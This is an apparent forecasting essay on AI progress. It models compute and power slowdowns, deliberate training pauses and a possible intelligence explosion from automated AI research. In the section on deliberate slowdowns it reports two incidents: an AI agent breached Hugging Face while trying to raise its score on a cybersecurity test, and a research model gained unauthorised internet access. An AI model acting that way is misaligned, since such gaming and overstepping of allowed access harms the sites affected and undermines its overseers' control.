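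There has been time for only one small test of the 2025 break since METR's assessment. In early December, Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had published two new AECI scores, 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for the internal model. A commenter calculated that the best internal score had risen 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 points a year, which is close to the slope of the faster line. The old rate would have given 2.5 points in that time.

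But those two predictions differ by only two points. The same commenter noticed that an earlier Anthropic document listed 177.1 for the closely related Mythos 5.2, which is 2.3 points below the new figure for Fable 5.2. If Anthropic changed how it weights the benchmarks, that alone could have moved the score by as much as the two predictions differ.

The break also appears in Anthropic's scores on the public ECI, but the two indices measure much the same thing. Other developers' scores don't clearly show it. No public measurement identifies the cause, because METR's reasons remain secret and studies of uplift are too imprecise. Anthropic could provide such a measurement by publishing how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on each model, or by randomly withholding AI from some research projects and comparing their progress with that of the others.

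So the 2025 break meets the first condition weakly, the second only in part and the third not at all. That is enough to use Anthropic's faster rate in forecasts of its next few models, but not to conclude that a feedback loop has begun or to double the forecast for every developer.

A feedback regime can still qualify as one that the data don't yet show. It has a clear mechanism, in which better AI does more of the research and so produces better AI. The trigger might be AECI growth of more than 40 points a year over any six months of 2027, with training compute still on trend. That is a rise of more than 20 points in six months, compared with 14.5 if growth stays at 29 points a year. The 5.5-point gap is more than twice the recent discrepancy of 2.3 points.

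Whether to include this regime then depends on the date being forecast. If the rate doubles over a year, the score after three months is less than one point above the constant-rate line, so a forecaster predicting the March score can leave the regime out. After six months the gap is about three points, and after a year it is 13.

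## Model a slowdown or plateau

No public measure yet shows the frontier slowing, so a slowdown, like the feedback regime, needs a mechanism and a measurable trigger before it belongs in a forecast. The mechanism is a shortage of inputs. AI companies have multiplied their computing power several times over each year, and they can't do that for long without running short of money, chips or electricity. Forecasters can estimate when growth in each input must slow and how much capability depends on it. They can't get that timing from a curve bent to fit past scores, like the failed plateau forecast of 2025.

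### When each input has to slow

Spending has the clearest limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share. If Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

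Growth in total computing power depends on how much companies spend, which is already close to $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world output. To sustain fourfold annual growth, spending would have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* reports a Bank of America forecast that implies spending growth of about 45% a year from 2026, compared with the recent 70% at the largest cloud companies. Since a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, the computing power purchased would then grow about 1.9-fold a year.

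So a slowdown is very likely unless AI transforms the economy, but its date is uncertain. The share calculation gives about 2030, and the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts fairly quick growth in training compute until 2029–2031. The latest data show little sign of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

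Delays in getting chips and buildings limit growth. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent a few million dollars' worth of chips almost at once, but that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a new $300 billion chip factory takes four to five. Companies therefore have to commit more money before they know what their last investment earned. This should slow growth gradually, but forecasters can't use it to date the slowdown exactly.

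Power is already a constraint in some places. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from 485 in 2025, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In the same outlook, the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts and treats power grids as the real bottleneck, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). If they ran continuously at full capacity, those sites would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, or 85% of the projected increase for all data centres.

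IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* expects power use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. OpenAI's figures suggest that each watt provides about a third more computing power every year, because its power capacity tripled in 2025 while its compute quadrupled. If that holds for the whole industry, the world's AI compute will grow by about

$$1.25\times1.33\approx1.7$$

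times a year, compared with three times in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate would fall by more than half.

That would be a large slowdown, but the projection is uncertain. For years, the same agency's solar scenarios showed growth levelling off too early. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that bottlenecks make faster growth less likely in the near term, but investment in removing them could raise demand further after 2030. A shortage of grid connections may therefore slow growth for a few years and then ease.

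The length of training runs has a more definite limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, its growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

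Data is the least certain limit. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that AI companies would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. But they can train on the same text more than once or have models write new text. Reinforcement learning doesn't need more text, but it does need tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Reinforcement learning compute has grown fast from a very small base, and its growth must also slow once it makes up a large share of training compute. Suppose it starts at 1% of the total and grows 20-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share then rises fivefold a year and reaches half after about 2.4 years. After that it can grow little faster than the total, so its growth falls to about fourfold a year. If the 2.4 years began with the release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, the slowdown would come in early 2027. The argument is sound,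 but I made up these numbers, and companies keep the real shares secret. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no such slowdown so far.

### Slower growth is much more likely than a plateau

The world's stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped growing. Suppose the stock has just tripled from one unit to three, and companies keep spending the same amount every year. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year and nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, and its growth then approaches 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI similarly says there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

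Capability would stop rising only if compute and algorithms both stopped improving, or if extra effective compute stopped producing extra capability. The first could happen because of a worldwide ban or a war that destroyed chip production. The second is roughly what Lunt predicts for language models. Shortages of money or electricity are no reason to expect the second, so a forecaster who includes a plateau needs separate evidence for it.

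### What happens if growth in compute halves

Suppose the time horizon $H$ depends on training compute $C$ and an algorithmic multiplier $A$, whose product is effective compute:

$$H\propto(AC)^{\gamma}.$$

The horizon doubles $\gamma(g_C+g_A)$ times a year, where $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the number of times compute and the algorithmic multiplier double each year. This scenario assumes that compute grows fourfold a year ($g_C=2$) until January 2028 and then only doubles each year ($g_C=1$). For algorithms, it uses the 3.5-fold yearly gain ($g_A\approx1.8$) that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) infer from METR's data in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

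If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the doubling time lengthens by a factor of

$$\frac{2+1.8}{1+1.8}\approx1.36.$$

A four-month doubling time becomes 5.4 months, and a seven-month one becomes 9.5. The constant $\gamma$ cancels, but the results do depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, which would turn the four-month doubling time into anything from 4.6 to 6 months.

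In the second version, researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard model from economics:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is the compute used for experiments, $\lambda$ is how much it helps, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run $g_A=(\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$, so if growth in experiment compute also halves, algorithmic progress halves with it. The doubling time then doubles, from four months to eight.

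These two versions can also happen in sequence. Algorithmic progress takes months to adjust, so the doubling time would first lengthen to about 5.4 months and then drift towards eight. When Whitfill and colleagues add a growing number of human researchers to their model, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%, which gives a doubling time of 7.3 months.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI distinguishes algorithms that help models of any size from those that seem to help only large ones. If much of the progress comes from the second kind, slower growth in training compute would reduce the gains from algorithms even if researchers had all the compute they wanted for experiments.

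The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a four-month doubling time.

| From January 2028 | Doubling time | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 months | 3,600 hours | 29,000 hours |
| Compute growth halves | 5.4 months | 2,100 hours | 9,700 hours |
| Algorithmic progress halves too | 8 months | 1,300 hours | 3,600 hours |
| Plateau | None | 450 hours | 450 hours |

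By January 2029, a year after the change, the slower of the two slowdowns is 1.5 doublings below the unbroken trend. Year-ahead forecasts have missed by up to about two doublings, so the gap is within past error and a forecaster could leave this slowdown out of a forecast for that date. By January 2030 the gap is three doublings, and leaving the slowdown out would be a mistake. The plateau falls that far below the trend in one year.

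### A published forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

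The model assumes that the horizon rises by the same percentage with each doubling of compute. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms within each family are nearly the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training text for every size of Llama 3.1. The largest models still fell a little below the line. Allowing for that flattening lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

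Neither delay happened, as GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week by November 2026. The model assumes a fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in the horizon, estimated from 2018–2025 data, but reinforcement learning seems to have changed that ratio. The model also assumes that AI doesn't speed up research enough to outweigh a shortage of compute. The calculation's dates are obsolete, but it is still useful for estimating how much a given slowdown in compute would lengthen the current doubling time.

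### New methods replace old ones

This failure illustrates the usual reply to forecasts of a slowdown, that researchers find a new method when an old one stops producing gains. Each method follows an S-curve, and a series of S-curves can add up to a steady trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, which many people took as a sign that scaling had stopped working. But the time horizon kept growing, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Pre-training could still produce gains too, and OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

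The reply is good evidence against assuming that progress will end with the current method. It is weaker as a reason to expect no slowdown at all, because nothing guarantees that the next method will arrive on time. Suppose new methods arrive at random, once every four years on average, which is about the gap between GPT-3 in 2020 and o1 in 2024. The chance that none arrives within two years of the old one running out is

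$$e^{-2/4}\approx61\%.$$

That is probably too high, since companies start work on new methods before they need them. One gap is also very little evidence about the average. Still, a trend that looks steady over ten years could easily include two slow years.

The other weakness is that the methods share inputs. Pre-training and reinforcement learning use the same chips and electricity, so switching between them doesn't get around a shortage of chips or electricity. A new method would have to get more capability from each unit of compute, and keep doing so every year that growth in compute stayed slow.

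### Deliberate slowdowns

AI companies can also slow down on purpose. Because this is a decision, it can start or end within days, and extrapolating spending or power won't predict it. It needs a separate regime with its own triggers.

Incidents led OpenAI to pause training twice in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the first pause came in the summer, after an AI agent breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's November statement *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

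Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. Its chief executive announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

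These pauses are too short to matter much for a trend. If a horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would shift the trend line down by about a third of a doubling, which is no more than the usual scatter around it. OpenAI's 11-day pause would shift it down by less than a tenth of a doubling.

The actual effect of Anthropic's delay is probably smaller still, because its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay that makes one company lose its lead hardly changes the frontier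 if its rivals carry on.

A standing rule could have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These results are not independent of Lifland's because both use the same takeoff model.

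A deliberate slowdown would lower the time horizon by two doublings only if every leading developer stopped for about eight months. A forecaster could define the trigger as a law or international agreement that halts frontier training for at least that long, and count shorter pauses as noise. Amodei opposes a halt but wants a slower pace at which progress "will still seem fast", as he put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

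A waiting period would need a different trigger, because it doesn't stop any training. It slows progress only to the extent that the newest model would have sped up research more than the one before it.

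## Model a feedback loop from automated AI research

A waiting period slows progress only because each new AI model speeds up the research behind the next one, and the same effect could accelerate progress. Better AI adds research labour, which combines with computing power for experiments to produce better algorithms, and those lead to better AI. Most technologies help to improve themselves a little without causing runaway growth (engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades), so a forecaster has to estimate how strong this loop is.

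### The idea-production equation

Economists usually model research with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for a compute slowdown. Here the input is research labour $L$ instead of compute for experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $\theta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g_A=\theta\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

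More labour raises the growth rate, while past progress lowers it because researchers find the easiest improvements first. If $\beta=1$, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast once the algorithms are twice as good. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the team doubles the pace if $\lambda=1$, but raises it by less if $\lambda$ is lower, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

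As long as humans do the research, a company has to keep hiring to keep up a steady pace. Hiring exactly offsets the growing difficulty when $\lambda g_L=\beta g_A$, where $g_L$ is the growth rate of labour. Rearranging gives the returns to research effort, usually called $r$:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L}.$$

$r$ is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. If labour and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, $r$ is 1.

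Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$ and

$$g_A\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress therefore accelerates if $\lambda>\beta$, or equivalently $r>1$. Each doubling of labour then more than doubles efficiency, which allows labour to more than double again. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion because it requires no new chips.

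The table shows three cases with $\beta=1$ and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| $r$ | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.4 | 6 weeks | 11 days | 17 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. At $r=0.7$, progress slows but never stops. At $r=1.4$, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, so the equation must stop holding before then, as must Roodman's curve for the world economy. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, they have produced 2.3, 2.7 and 3.7 doublings.

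### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded in 2025 that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which also implies an $r$ above 1.

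The evidence for this is thin. The 90% intervals for $r$ in the three areas start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so two of them include fading progress. The estimates use the number of authors on published papers to measure the number of researchers. They also come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some gains attributed to algorithms may have come from larger training runs, which would make $r$ look too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make $r$ look too low.

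Another problem is that the estimates use the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a more capable model adds to the workforce in the same proportion as a cheaper one, and they call this assumption potentially questionable.

The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so even a reliable value of $r$ wouldn't determine it. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, $r$ is again 1.4, but the pace takes 31 months instead of 17 to rise tenfold.

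### The strength of the loop before full automation

Humans still do part of the research, so today's loop is weaker than the one in the table. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it by multiplying its links together. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$r\times\varepsilon_{\text{effort}}\times\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}>1,$$

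where $\varepsilon_{\text{effort}}$ is how much research effort responds to better AI, and $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ is how much AI improves when its algorithms do.

Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Research effort therefore has to double for every 4.5 points that AI gains, or rise by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable productivity gain. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, productivity has doubled every eight points, or risen by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

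Two of the inputs could change that conclusion. If the true uplift was 1.6-fold, as Greenblatt estimated, productivity doubled only every 24 points and the loop is much too weak. But $r$ was calculated assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, $r$ would be 1.6 and research effort would have to double only every 7.3 points, close to the doubling every eight points that the staff's own estimate implies.

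### Experiments as a second input

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. To include it, we can replace $L$ with research effort $F$, which combines labour with compute for experiments, $E$. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas form:

$$F=E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}.$$

If $E$ stays fixed, progress accelerates only when $(1-\gamma)r>1$. If labour and compute matter equally, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and an $r$ of 1.4 acts like 0.7. Progress then fades, as in the table's first row, instead of exploding, as in its last.

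The Cobb–Douglas form is only one possibility. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. In the next table, research labour grows while compute for experiments stays fixed, and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| How labour and compute combine | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
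| Good substitutes ($\sigma=2$) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| Cobb–Douglas ($\sigma=1$) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Complements ($\sigma=0.5$) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Strict complements ($\sigma=0$) | No change | No change | No change |

If researchers and experiments are good substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still $r>1$, because enough AI researchers can make up for the missing experiments. If they are complements, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as the algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which is hard to believe.

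Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

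Their second estimate counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though compute got cheaper. This estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. The same 27 data points therefore support an explosion if research needs compute, but support its impossibility if research needs large experiments.

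The second estimate has the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for how OpenAI divided its compute, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They suggest that a company could measure $\sigma$ by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

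### How much must AI speed up researchers?

In November 2026, Cotra reasoned backwards through the feedback loop. She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, and asked how much faster its researchers must be working.

| Quantity | Speed-up | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | METR is right about the size and the main cause |
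| Algorithms | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Labour, at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour sped up |
| Labour, by November | About 10 times | Ideas got harder to find during the months of faster progress |

Algorithmic progress has to speed up more than overall progress because it is only part of it. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, their contribution must triple to double the total growth rate, and if they supplied two thirds, it must grow 2.5 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

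The next step uses the Cobb–Douglas form with $\gamma$ equal to a half. Tripling research effort through labour alone then takes nine times the labour, because $9^{0.5}=3$. This figure depends heavily on labour's exponent. If the exponent were one third instead of a half, doubling research effort would take 8 times the labour and tripling it would take 27 times.

The step also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If Anthropic increased research labour and experiment compute by the same factor, a labour uplift of 2 to 3 times would be enough to explain the acceleration, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of it would fall below half. METR's finding that growth in training compute didn't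 speed up doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs larger.

Diminishing returns are the least certain part. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year but have improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. They are then 2.3 times as good as they would have been, which makes further progress harder. With $\lambda=\beta=1$, keeping up the faster pace takes about 32 times the normal labour. With Chan and colleagues' values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, it takes about 12 times. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore reasonable but could be far off, and she says the answer may be substantially higher or lower.

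A tenfold uplift in this sense is a much larger gain than giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on $r$ and $\sigma$, and a single estimate of today's speed can't determine either.

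### The AI Futures Model, Davidson's model and GATE

To put dates on the loop, a forecaster needs a simulation. The best-known recent one comes from the team behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier, separate models of automation and takeoff with one that covers both. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder**, the full automation of coding
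- **Superhuman AI Researcher**, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, which is better than the top human experts at virtually every task
- **superintelligence**, which is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task

The model first sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. As AI gets closer to that level, coding gets faster and the company runs more experiments. AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill called research taste, and replaces human researchers whose taste is worse than its own. Average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get research effort, which is an input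 to the idea-production equation.

The results depend most on the requirement for an Automated Coder. The original version set this requirement using METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

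In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. They prefer uplift, and their simplest version takes only three numbers. If uplift is now $u_0$, an Automated Coder needs $u^*$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$t=D\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

With Kokotajlo's median values, which are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, the Automated Coder arrives in 21 months, in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, brings the date forward by six months. The current uplift matters most. If it were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would more than double, to spring 2030. METR has not been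 able to measure the current uplift well in its trials.

Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that the time horizon, uplift and revenue give similar dates for an Automated Coder. But they put all three into the same model, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the rest of the model is right. After METR's report, they used simpler extrapolations alongside the model and moved their dates earlier.

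The AI Futures Model mainly covers research inside a leading company. Tom Davidson's earlier compute-centric model, described in *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), covers more of the economy. It starts with guesses at how much training compute AI would need to do every cognitive task and how much less it would need to do a fifth of them. As AI crosses the gap between these two levels, it speeds up research on chips and software, and investors spend more on AI. The size of the gap strongly affects the speed of takeoff, much as the requirement for an Automated Coder strongly affects the AI Futures Model's dates.

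Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy in more detail. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. It calculates investment instead of assuming it, and includes adjustment costs that limit how fast companies can expand. GATE is therefore better suited to questions about output and investment, such as whether automation would earn enough to pay for the next round of chips. It is less useful for studying the months after one company automates its own research. Loops that run through the wider economy are slower than the software loop because they require new data centres and factories.

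### Earlier automation and a self-sustaining explosion

Some readers of METR's report concluded that AI would automate its own research sooner, and others concluded that progress would then explode. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence for the first conclusion and moderate evidence for the second.

Automation without an explosion could still be very fast, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose that $r$ is 0.7, and that the compute available to AI researchers triples every year. Labour then grows with both the algorithms and the chips, and progress settles at a steady rate:

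$$g_A=\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_{\text{chips}}\approx2.3\,g_{\text{chips}}.$$

Algorithms would improve about 13-fold a year, compared with about 2.2-fold under a human workforce that tripled every year. If training compute also triples each year, overall progress would be roughly twice as fast, and it would slow again when chip growth slows. This simple case leaves out experiments, but it fits Davidson's view that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining acceleration.

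To judge whether the acceleration would sustain itself, Davidson goes through the loop one link at a time.

**From better AI to more research labour.** Davidson has changed his mind most about this link, which now looks much stronger to him. Labour seems to have grown greatly while Anthropic's capability score, the AECI, gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress. But the link may still be too weak. A tenfold labour uplift over a year in which the AECI rose 29 points means that labour doubled about every nine points. If labour is only half of research effort, effort doubled about every 17 points, much more slowly than the doubling every 4.5 points that Cunningham and colleagues require. Uplift may have grown faster than this average in recent months.

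**From more labour to more research effort.** The pace of progress doubled even though growth in training compute did not speed up. Davidson first wrote that this ruled out strong bottleneck views, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute growth speeds up too. Six days later, he revised his post to say only that it counts against the most extreme of those views. The weaker claim is better because growth in compute for experiments may have sped up, as Tadepalli argues. A doubling also can't rule out a bottleneck that caps progress at several times today's pace, which Davidson considers more plausible.

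Davidson thinks the link from more effort to better AI looks a little stronger, because part of the acceleration seems to have come from AI progress being easier than expected. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI provided the extra labour should raise their estimate of this link instead, unless other inputs sped up. However, a productive new method such as reinforcement learning may speed up progress for several years without changing $r$ in the long run.

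Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

### The bottleneck debate

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who doubts that takeoff will be fast, thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Much of the wider disagreement is about what would limit research once labour became abundant.

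#### Experiments

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously.

One reply is that researchers were useful when companies had a hundredth of today's compute. If each researcher needs no more compute than before, today's stock could support a hundred times as many. The reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because experiments on larger models then use up the extra compute. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case either, as Whitfill and Wu note, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

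The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that AI might learn to do it better. A fixed improvement would raise the ceiling only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for the acceleration to continue.

#### Tasks that resist automation

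A few tasks that only humans can do could hold up everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. When AI takes over a task, human researchers move to the ones that remain. With unlimited AI labour, the most that research can speed up is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows a speed-up of at most six times, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. If the tasks were strict complements, the limits would be only 2 and 10.

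An explosion is therefore possible without complete automation, but AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough. The compute needed to run it also has to fall quickly enough, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each requirement has its own version of $r$, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for taking over new tasks (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for reducing the compute needed (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations.

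The usual objection may focus on the wrong weakness, since running costs are the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. The share of simulations with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth where efficiency improves slowest to 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest. The 49% is still not a real-world forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

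AI may also speed up only some kinds of algorithmic work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that ends by itself. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. Further work on that process can never raise the gain above twofold. A forecaster who saw only the spurt could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

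#### Results that depend on scale

The objection about algorithms that work well only in large models worries me least when compute is growing and most when it is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is 44% of the first. If compute stopped growing and only the small-scale kind of progress continued, an $r$ of 1.4 would fall to about 0.6. In their most extreme example, capability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the training compute. Once compute is the smaller of the two, better algorithms add nothing until the company builds larger computers.

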